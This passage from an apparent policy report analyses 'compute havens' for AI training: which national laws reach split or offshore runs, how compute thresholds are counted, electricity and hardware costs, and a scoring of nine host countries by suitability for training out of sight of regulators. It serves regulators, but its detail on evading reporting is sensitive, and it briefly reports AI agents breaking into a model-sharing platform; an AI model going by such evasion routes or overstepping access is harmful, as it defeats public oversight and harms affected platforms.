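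A developer that split a run among compute havens would be doing distributed training. A government could put pressure on its head office, its investors or the few large data centres it had contracts with. Large developers already train across several data centres at home, mainly because no single place can easily supply enough electricity. Epoch AI studied a hypothetical run that would draw 10 gigawatts across 23 sites joined by about 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would average about 435 megawatts each, so few countries could host even one of them without their governments noticing.

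With decentralised training, there may be nobody whom a government could order to stop. Kryś and colleagues worry about this most for networks whose members coordinate directly, admit newcomers without anyone's approval and replace machines that fail. But they note that no training project had become fully decentralised, and that still seems roughly true. *Agora* (2026), a more recent design for training over the internet, lets participants check each other's credentials without a central server, but a central "Authorizer" still admits them and assigns their work. If volunteers chose their own work, they could overload the popular parts of the model and leave too few machines for the others. An authority with power over the Authorizer could at least stop new members from joining.

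### Covenant-72B and the growth of volunteer runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest volunteer run with published results. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part without approval, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 17 in each round.

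The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged compressed updates to the model. Each sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the remainder for later rounds. Because volunteers might cheat or make mistakes, a validator checked a sample of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether an update helped more on the participant's assigned data than on other data, which made it harder to copy someone else's work.

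Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took only 70 seconds with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second, but these figures are inconsistent. At the stated compression, one update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take around ten minutes. The times roughly match if the limit was really 500 megabytes (4 gigabits) a second, which is easy for a data centre but well beyond most home connections. Either way, the "volunteers" in this run were people or companies with hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

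Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, but did worse on several other tests. Meta trained Llama 2 70B in the ordinary way in 2023, on nearly twice as many tokens. A loosely organised network therefore roughly matched a model that was almost three years old, with about 1/200 as much compute as the 10^26 threshold.

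Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute behind such internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. The largest internet runs still used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough raw power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin could reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that volunteer runs probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

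Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a run of late 2024, whereas growth of 20-fold a year would have produced an increase of about 40-fold between the two runs. This suggests slower growth, though one run is weak evidence for a trend. The distance to the frontier may also matter less than it seems, since by Kaplan's account most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Better algorithms, rather than more volunteers, could make runs of this size worth regulating.

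### Runs that crossed borders

The clearest cross-border cases involve small models. According to Kryś and colleagues, Prime Intellect and another start-up, Nous Research, have each trained models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. Training for Covenant-72B was open to participants anywhere, and Lidin and colleagues call it globally distributed, but they count participants by blockchain identity, not country.

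Larger developers have disclosed less. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, but neither has published the distances between them, so it's unclear whether either run crossed a border. Google's real-world test of Decoupled DiLoCo, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model, stayed inside the United States. Eight groups of chips in four regions trained about as fast as they would have in one building. Data-parallel training over the same connections was more than ten times slower, though the team calls that comparison somewhat contrived, since a serious project would have reserved more bandwidth.

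No record shows that any of these runs went abroad to avoid oversight. The developers cite scarce electricity, spare hardware and a wish to let more people take part. Kryś and colleagues think the same methods could help someone evade a compute threshold by dividing a run among several cloud companies, but they present this as a risk and are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

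## Which AI reporting rules follow a developer across a border

A government can regulate a training run only if the run has some connection, called a jurisdictional hook, to the government's territory, companies or customers. AI training has four possible hooks: the location of the chips, the developer's headquarters, the market where it sells the model, and the origin of the chips. Building data centres abroad removes only the first. The AI laws now in force mostly rely on the developer's headquarters or market, so a developer that moves its data centres to a compute haven but keeps its headquarters and customers will usually have to file the same reports as before.

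### What each hook can reach

Authority over the site is the most physical kind. The host country can send inspectors, demand records from the operator and, if necessary, cut the power. Other governments need the host's consent to do any of this.

A developer's seat is the country where it is incorporated or run. The government there can fine the company and question its executives no matter where the chips are. A company can move its seat too, but it would probably have to move its managers and many of its engineers, and some of them won't want to go.

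A market rule applies to developers that sell in a country. Moving abroad is least useful for avoiding this kind of rule, because the customers stay where they are. But the regulator may not learn of a model until it is nearly ready for sale, and the rule doesn't apply to a developer that chooses not to sell there.

The United States also claims authority over advanced accelerators made with American technology, even after export, and can attach conditions to the export licence. No government can learn from those conditions alone what the chips are being used to train.

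### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a rule tied to market access. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer established outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

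The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, so the security duties extend to a data centre in a haven. The developer must document how much compute the training used and how long it took, but the Act's list of required information doesn't include where the chips were.

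The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). It can't search a data centre in another country, but losing the European market would probably cost a developer with large sales there far more than writing the reports.

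### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and does not specify where the chips must be. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a model above that threshold or "initiated the training" of one. The second phrase probably covers a Californian company that orders a run abroad. The law's heavier duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million, so a company can't escape them by giving the run to a small subsidiary.

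All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large ones must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't set the safety standards itself. Developers must also tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, as LexBlog notes.

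California still needs legal authority over the company. That is easy to establish for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are all headquartered in the state, and harder for a foreign developer with no office or customers there. The penalties are also small. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs at least a hundred times that. A developer that wanted to avoid SB 53 could therefore break the law more cheaply than move abroad.

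New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer that trains elsewhere but has customers in New York is still covered. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

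California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, recommends mandatory standards, independent testing during and after training, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to act on these recommendations. Testing during training would affect a developer with sites abroad more than SB 53 does, because the testers would need access to the run while it was under way. California could demand that access from a company based in the state, but a host country with strict secrecy laws might forbid the operator to provide it.

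### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A decree sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and other criteria for the act's safety duties. A developer that meets them must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

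South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. This gives developers almost no reason to relocate a data centre. It also gives foreign developers little reason to comply, unless they value their standing with the Korean government.

### The missing federal rule in the United States

For about fifteen months, the United States required developers to report large training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls it the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to require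 quarterly reports from American companies and individuals, but never completed it.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed another rule, which would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers. The rule would help with compute havens in particular, because it would apply based on where the cloud company is based, which a foreign developer renting American-owned capacity can't change. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and it is still a proposal.

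The current federal arrangement concerns finished models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Even if so, the government first sees a model shortly before release, after training ends, and the arrangement gives nobody a routine way to learn of a training run in another country.

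Congress could still fill the gap. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November. It would set a national minimum for AI rules and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that build their own successors.

### What likely host countries require

Few of the countries that want to host large data centres seem to require developers to report a training run. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have published AI strategies and ethical principles, and Singapore and Malaysia have issued voluntary guidelines, but none of these sets a compute threshold above which a developer must notify the government. Malaysia also doesn't require data-centre operators to disclose their end users. India's 2025 guidelines are voluntary, and Japan's 2025 AI law calls for companies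 to cooperate with the government but has no compute threshold or fines.

More surprisingly, much the same is true of the EU. Its duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the EU market, so a foreign developer could rent a data centre in Finland, train a model for sale only in Asia, and owe no report under those provisions. EU law does require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, so the authorities would know that the data centre exists.

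In identifying a haven, whether the host would cooperate if another government asked about a training run matters more than whether it requires developers to report runs. Finland would almost certainly cooperate, but some other countries might have promised their customers that they won't. The lack of a reporting requirement can't be what separates a haven from an ordinary country, because most countries don't have one, including the United States at the federal level.

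### Data embassies

Some countries offer to let foreign law govern a data centre on their territory. The original purpose was to protect government records. A 2017 agreement lets Estonia keep backup copies of its state databases in Luxembourg, in premises that Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonia's permission. This arrangement is called a data embassy and works somewhat like a diplomatic one. Bahrain extended the idea to commercial customers in a 2018 decree, which keeps foreign users' data in Bahraini data centres subject to the law of the users' home country.

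Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, is more ambitious. It describes three arrangements:

- In a private hub, a foreign government has a data centre for its own use, with privileges and immunities that it agrees with Saudi Arabia.
- In an extended hub, a private operator runs the data centre under the foreign country's law, again with an agreement between the two governments.
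- In a virtual hub, a Saudi service provider hosts customers' data, and the law of a designated foreign state governs that data.

The effect on oversight depends on which foreign law applies. If a Californian developer trained a model in a hub under American law, American courts might find it easier to get records from the operator than they would in an ordinary Saudi data centre. The data embassy would then make oversight easier, unlike a haven. But if the hub were under the law of a country with no AI rules, Saudi Arabia would have limited its own power to inspect the hub, and no one else would have gained a duty to inspect it.

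If a developer trained a model in a hub, the EU would still regulate the model if it were sold in Europe, and American licence conditions would still apply to the chips. It is also unclear how far the draft reaches, because it deals mainly with data, and a government that wants to inspect a training run also needs to know how the chips are used. The agreements between governments would have to settle this, so it would make sense to add a duty to report large runs to them.

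### Counting compute for a run or for a site

The legal effect of splitting a training run depends on whether a rule counts compute per model or per site. Suppose a developer spreads a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP evenly over four sites, and the law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The run crosses the threshold if the law adds up all the compute used for a model, but no site reaches it if the law counts each site separately.

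All the AI laws described above count compute by model. The EU counts all compute from activities meant to improve the model before its release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A developer can't get below either threshold by moving its reinforcement learning to another country. But SB 53 doesn't mention generating training data, so a developer might argue that the compute used for it doesn't count in California.

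Executive Order 14110 used both approaches. Besides its threshold for models, it required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's existence, size and location. The requirement covered clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that thresholds on cluster size alone leave a gap, because a developer can spread a run over several clusters that are each below the threshold.

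| Rule | Main hook | Threshold | What it counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Market | 10^25 FLOP | All compute for the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | In practice, seat or market | 10^26 | Training and later changes to the model | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Site or market | 10^26 | All training of the model | Due in January 2027 |
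| South Korea AI Basic Act | Market | 10^26 FLOP, with other criteria | All training of the model | In force, with a grace period for fines |
| US Executive Order 14110, models | Mainly seat | 10^26 FLOP | Training of the model | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | Mainly site | 10^20 operations a second | Capacity of one site | Revoked in January 2025 |

Counting compute by model closes the gap in principle, but it relies on the developer to calculate the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists among the advantages of training compute that regulators can estimate it in advance and verify it afterwards. Verification is much easier with one data centre, where the operator's records of power and chip use should roughly match the developer's total. In a split run, each operator has records of only its own share, and an operator in a country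 with secrecy laws may refuse to provide them. Splitting a run among havens therefore doesn't remove the duty to report, but it does make a false report harder to detect. Reports from sites are useful mainly for checking what developers declare.

### A worked example

A developer headquartered in country X, which has no AI law, could train a model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by splitting the work equally among three sites, one in each of three other countries without AI rules. It could then sell the model in the EU.

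The three host countries and country X require no reporting. If the chips came under American export controls, the export licences may restrict who can use them, but those restrictions don't require anyone to report on the model.

The EU's rules apply in full. Each site contributed 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25, but the Act's threshold applies to the total. The developer must notify the Commission. If it planned from the start to sell in Europe, it should do so within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold, which could be before training ends. Before selling, it needs a representative in the EU and the technical documentation. It also has to carry out the safety tests and secure all three sites. If it refuses, the Commission can restrict the model's sale and impose a fine, although the fine could be hard to collect if the company has no assets in Europe.

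The model is below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea. If it had used ten times as much compute, selling it in New York or to Korean users would probably have triggered the laws there too. Whether California's law applied would depend on whether the developer did enough business in the state for its courts to have jurisdiction.

A developer that never sells its model and only uses it inside the company may be exempt from the EU's rules. According to an introductory recital to the AI Act, a developer's own model doesn't count as placed on the market if it serves purely internal processes, isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. If all of that is true, the developer in country X has no obligations to the EU for this model. But if the developer used it to produce training data for a smaller model and sold the smaller model in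 Europe, the compute used to generate the data would count toward the smaller model's total.

Under the version of SB 53 passed by the California Legislature, large frontier developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A company based in San Francisco would have to send these summaries for a model above 10^26 FLOP, even if it trained the model in three havens and never released it. The developer in country X would not have to send them if it had no connection with California.

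A compute haven makes the most difference in this last case, where the developer is based in a country without rules, trains in other such countries and has no customers. An outside government then has leverage only through the origin of the chips. It's hard to say how common this would be. Most companies that can afford a large run need to sell something to pay for it, but governments don't, and a company might use its best model only for its own research for months before releasing anything.

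### Frontier models below 10^26

Lawmakers chose 10^26 FLOP when they expected the most capable models to exceed it. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not, including some at the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, so omitting those stages doesn't explain the shortfall. Willison (2025) quotes a writer who reported hearing from Anthropic that its earlier Sonnet 3.7 model also fell below that level and cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

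Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that much of the recent progress in AI came from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes its training is more efficient. This makes the proposal less self-serving than it might seem, although he concedes that he can't see other companies' figures.

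David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and help well-funded ones. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his estimate that the leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. Both descriptions could be accurate if a few of the largest models use that much and the rest use far less. His worry about cost is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's, set at $500 million, would address much of it by exempting small companies from the heavier duties.

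Better algorithms will also make a lower threshold less effective over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that improved algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have taken about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below the European threshold. The article recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having some way to update it. California has such a mechanism, which requires its Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

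Lower thresholds would cover smaller sites. By the earlier estimates, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 4,000 to 6,000 H100s, and the servers would draw roughly 5 to 7.5 megawatts. Far more countries could host such a run than one ten times larger, and some treaty proposals would set even lower limits. A regulator that lowers its threshold will find it harder to track every possible site, so it will have to rely more on where the developer is based and on the developer's customers and chip suppliers.

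## Ranking possible host countries by power, capacity, connectivity and regulation

A compute haven needs electricity, data centres, cables and a supply of chips as well as light rules, and some countries with no AI rules have little of the other four. Ranking countries on all five gives a rough idea of where reporting agreements or inspections would help most.

### Compute North, South and Desert

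Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first attempt to map the AI chips that anyone can rent from a large cloud company. In October 2023 they used the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list every cloud region, meaning a group of linked data centres that customers select by location. They also noted which of Nvidia's main AI chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries had AI chips. China had 27 of these 101 regions and the United States had 22, which together is almost as many as the rest of the world combined.

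They sorted countries by the best chip on offer. The "Compute North", made up of the United States, China and 15 others, had Nvidia's A100 or H100, the most useful chips for training at the time. The 13 countries of the "Compute South" had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models. All other countries were the "Compute Desert" and had no AI chips in these public clouds.

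None of the nine countries scored below was in the Compute North. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were in the Compute South. The other four were in the Compute Desert. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Norway were there because their cloud regions had no AI chips, and Kazakhstan and Paraguay because they had no cloud regions.

The UAE's place in the Desert looks odd now that it is among the fastest places in the world to build an AI data centre. The mismatch is due partly to the date of the census and partly to what it left out. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted regions, so one with a few dozen chips counts as much as one with tens of thousands. Cloud companies keep their chip numbers secret, and none of the ten experts interviewed would or could supply them. The census also omits Google's own AI chips and all private clusters. The missing private clusters matter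 most here, because a developer looking for a haven would probably lease a whole site rather than rent chips by the hour from Amazon.

The Oxford researchers added three European cloud companies in a follow-up. They found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The number of countries with training hardware rose from 17 to 24. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, although the first census had also found AI chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Either the cloud companies had retired their old V100s there or the researchers had stopped counting them.

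### Where the large AI sites are

The large majority of the biggest sites are still in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China about 14 per cent. In November 2026, Epoch AI was using satellite images and permits to track 99 large AI data centres, whose computing equipment could together draw 15.7 gigawatts. The examples Epoch AI names outside the United States are two sites in Johor, Malaysia.

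That database is far from complete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September that it covered 44 per cent of global AI compute. The average site in the database has about 160 megawatts of computing equipment, and a much smaller site could easily be missing.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. It lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. Some of these projects will shrink or never open, but a haven wouldn't need a large share of the world's compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the global total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need 60,000 H100s by the higher estimate, which is 0.35 per cent of that total.

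A map of sites also shows little about who controls them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of total investment value. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent by value. These figures are rough, because more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator and the data end in 2024. A site in a country with no AI rules is a much poorer haven if Microsoft runs it, because Microsoft has to obey American law. The scores below cover only the host country's own rules, so they overstate the risk wherever American operators dominate.

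### What cheap electricity is worth

Cheap power is Paraguay's main attraction for data centres, and a large part of the attraction of Kazakhstan and northern Norway. How much it would help them depends on electricity's share of the cost of AI computing.

Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 accelerators. Hashrate Index gives its maximum power as about 230 kilowatts, or 3.2 kilowatts per accelerator. By Epoch AI's estimate for the previous generation, switches and other computing equipment add 14 per cent. Cooling and other losses add 14 per cent again on average, according to Epoch AI's cost model. An accelerator that ran at full power all year would therefore use

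3.2 × 1.14 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 36,400 kilowatt-hours.

This costs about $1,450 at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and $3,640 at 10 cents.

The hardware costs far more. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that cloud companies pay about $7.8 million for the rack. Epoch AI multiplies server prices by 0.24 to get a yearly cost that covers depreciation and the cost of capital. At that rate, one accelerator costs about $26,000 a year. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* lists the older GB300 rack at about $5 million and 140 kilowatts, which gives almost the same ratio of hardware cost to power.

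| Per accelerator and year | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 36,400 kWh | 22,100 kWh |
| Cost at 4 cents | $1,450 | $890 |
| Cost at 10 cents | $3,640 | $2,210 |
| Hardware | $26,000 | $16,700 |
| Saving from cheap power, as a share of hardware cost | 8% | 8% |

The 8 per cent figure is on the high side, because few chips run at full power all year. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* also reports rack prices of up to $8.8 million, which would make electricity matter even less. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts the full cost of owning a Vera Rubin accelerator, including electricity, at $3.57 an hour, or about $31,300 a year. Cutting the price of power from 10 cents to 4 cents a kilowatt-hour would save at most 7 per cent of that, and about 4 per cent if the rack drew 190 kilowatts and ran at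 the 71 per cent utilisation that Epoch AI assumes.

Building quickly is worth more than cheap power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. A one-year delay cut the value of an American site worth about $10 billion by $543 million, while doubling its electricity price from about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour cut it by $441 million. On those figures, saving 6 cents per kilowatt-hour is worth roughly $350 million over the life of the site, the same as avoiding a six-month delay. Cheap power can therefore make up for a country being half a year slower than its rivals, but not for a wait of several years for a power line or an inability to get chips.

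Cheap power matters more for older chips. If used accelerators sold for a fifth of the new price and drew the same power, the saving on electricity would be about 40 per cent of the yearly hardware cost. Countries with cheap power might therefore accumulate second-hand chips well before they receive the latest ones, and regulators who set low compute thresholds would have more reason to watch those countries.

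### Criteria and weights

The scoring is this report's own, and another author could reasonably choose different numbers. Each country gets 0 to 4 points on each of seven criteria. A higher score means the country would better suit a developer who wanted to train a large model out of sight of other governments, so strict rules earn few points.

| Criterion | Measure | 4 points | 0 points | Weight |
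|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Industrial power price per kWh | 5 cents or less | Over 20 cents | 10 |
| Grid | Spare power and time to connect a large site | Under two years | No connection on offer | 20 |
| Capacity | Megawatts of AI and cloud sites, running or under construction | A gigawatt or more | No site big enough for a whole run of 10^26 FLOP | 15 |
| Cables | Sea and land cables, and how independent their routes are | Many sea cables on separate routes | Under 1 gigabit a second | 10 |
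| Rules | AI reporting duties and their enforcement | No duty and little means of checking | Government inspects large runs | 20 |
| Chips | Lawful access to advanced accelerators | Close American ally, no licence needed | Embargo | 15 |
| Safety | Political and security risk to the owner | Stable, with no serious threat | War or likely seizure | 10 |

A price of up to 8 cents scores 3 points, up to 13 cents scores 2, and up to 20 cents scores 1. The other intermediate scores are judgements. Price counts half as much as the grid because paying 4 cents instead of 10 makes up for only about six months of waiting. Cables have a low weight because the better low-communication methods need only about a gigabit a second, which every country here can supply. The safety score covers the risk of armed attack and the quality of government, which Dharmapala and Hines found to matter for tax havens.

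The main figures behind the scores vary in reliability. The power prices are rounded from 2024 and 2025 tariffs, and large customers often negotiate their own rates, so the prices may well be off by a cent or two. That would usually change one score by at most one point and a country's total by at most 2.5 out of 100.

| Country | Power price (US cents per kWh) | Cloud regions, October 2023 (with AI chips) | Large projects |
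|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | About 11 | 1 (1) | Two Johor sites in Epoch AI's database, November 2026 |
| UAE | 8–10 | 3 (0) | 5 GW campus; first 1.4 GW expected by January 2028 |
| Saudi Arabia | About 5 | 2 (1) | One 1.5 GW and two 1 GW projects announced |
| Indonesia | About 6 | 5 (2) | Smaller cloud sites |
| Thailand | About 12 | 3 (2) | $3.8 billion TikTok hosting project, approved January 2025 |
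| Brazil | 8–13 | 5 (1) | 1.5 GW and 1 GW projects announced |
| Norway | 3–5 in the north | 1 (0) | 230 MW AI site near Narvik, announced July 2025 |
| Paraguay | 4–5 | None | Mostly cryptocurrency mining |
| Kazakhstan | 5–7 | None | 100 MW AI site, announced November 2025 |

### The nine countries

| Country | Price | Grid | Capacity | Cables | Rules | Chips | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
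| Malaysia | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UAE | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Indonesia | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Thailand | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Brazil | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Norway | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Paraguay | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Kazakhstan | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Malaysia scores 3 or 4 on every criterion except the price of power. New data centres there wait less than three years for a grid connection, according to figures Phillips-Robins and colleagues take from the International Energy Agency and local reporting. In Germany the wait can be as long as seven years.

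The UAE is the only country to score 4 for its grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large site there takes 22 months from approval to first operation, two months less than in the United States, because officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. The government could also use that control to find out what runs in the big data centres, so the country scores 3 rather than 4 for its rules.

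War is the UAE's main weakness as a host. Iran's military has publicly threatened AI sites in the region, including the one OpenAI and its partners plan in Abu Dhabi. By one estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the cost of insuring $100 million of Gulf property against war rose nineteen-fold to $5 million after fighting broke out in 2026. In their baseline, which ignores the war, an Emirati site is worth 3.5 per cent more than an American one. It would be worth 1.7 per cent less in a short war and 7.8 per cent less in a long one.

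Saudi Arabia has cheaper electricity than its neighbour but fewer finished sites. Many of the region's cables share the Red Sea route, and damage to cables near Jeddah in September 2025 slowed internet traffic as far away as India. Under the American rules of October 2023, exports of advanced chips to both Gulf states and Kazakhstan need a licence, although each Gulf state has since negotiated large purchases. Exports to the other six countries did not need one under those rules unless the buyer had its headquarters in a restricted country such as China.

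Indonesia's main island, Java, has more power stations than it needs, which improves the country's scores for price and grid. Indonesia's data centres are still fairly small, and much of its international internet traffic passes through Singapore. Thailand has attracted larger projects, but its power is more expensive and its politics are less stable. Its courts removed prime ministers in 2024 and 2025, and its army fought Cambodia's along their border in 2025.

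Brazil promotes its plentiful hydroelectric and solar power to AI companies, according to Computer Weekly. However, it often lacks the transmission lines to carry that power to new customers. Its regulators are also more willing to intervene than those of most countries on this list. In July 2024 the data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and lifted the order only after Meta agreed to changes. A developer who wanted to avoid regulators' questions would notice that decision, even though it had nothing to do with the size of a training run.

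Norway is included for comparison, as it has cheap power and good government but does monitor its data centres. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that operators must register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Operators don't have to report each training run, but the authorities know whom to ask. Norway gets 1 point for its rules and loses some for its grid, because more companies want connections than the network can take.

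Paraguay owns half the output of Itaipú, one of the world's largest hydroelectric dams, though rising demand at home is using up the surplus. It has no AI law. Its international internet traffic has to cross Brazil or Argentina, and its large computing halls mostly mine bitcoin. Paraguay scores 0 for capacity because no AI site there is known to be large enough for a whole run of 10^26 FLOP.

Kazakhstan ranks last. It runs short of electricity in winter and buys some from Russia, and it has already cut off cryptocurrency miners to protect the grid. Its internet cables run mostly overland through Russia and China. It also adopted a general AI law in November 2025, which gives its officials at least some legal basis for asking questions.

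### Adding or multiplying the scores

The simplest total is a weighted sum. With scores s and weights w,

sum = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇) / 4,

which gives 100 to a country with full marks. For Malaysia it is (20 + 60 + 60 + 40 + 60 + 45 + 30) / 4, or about 79.

A sum lets a strength in one area cancel a weakness in another, which is often wrong for havens. Norway's excellent cables don't make up for the fact that its government knows where the data centres are. The alternative is to multiply:

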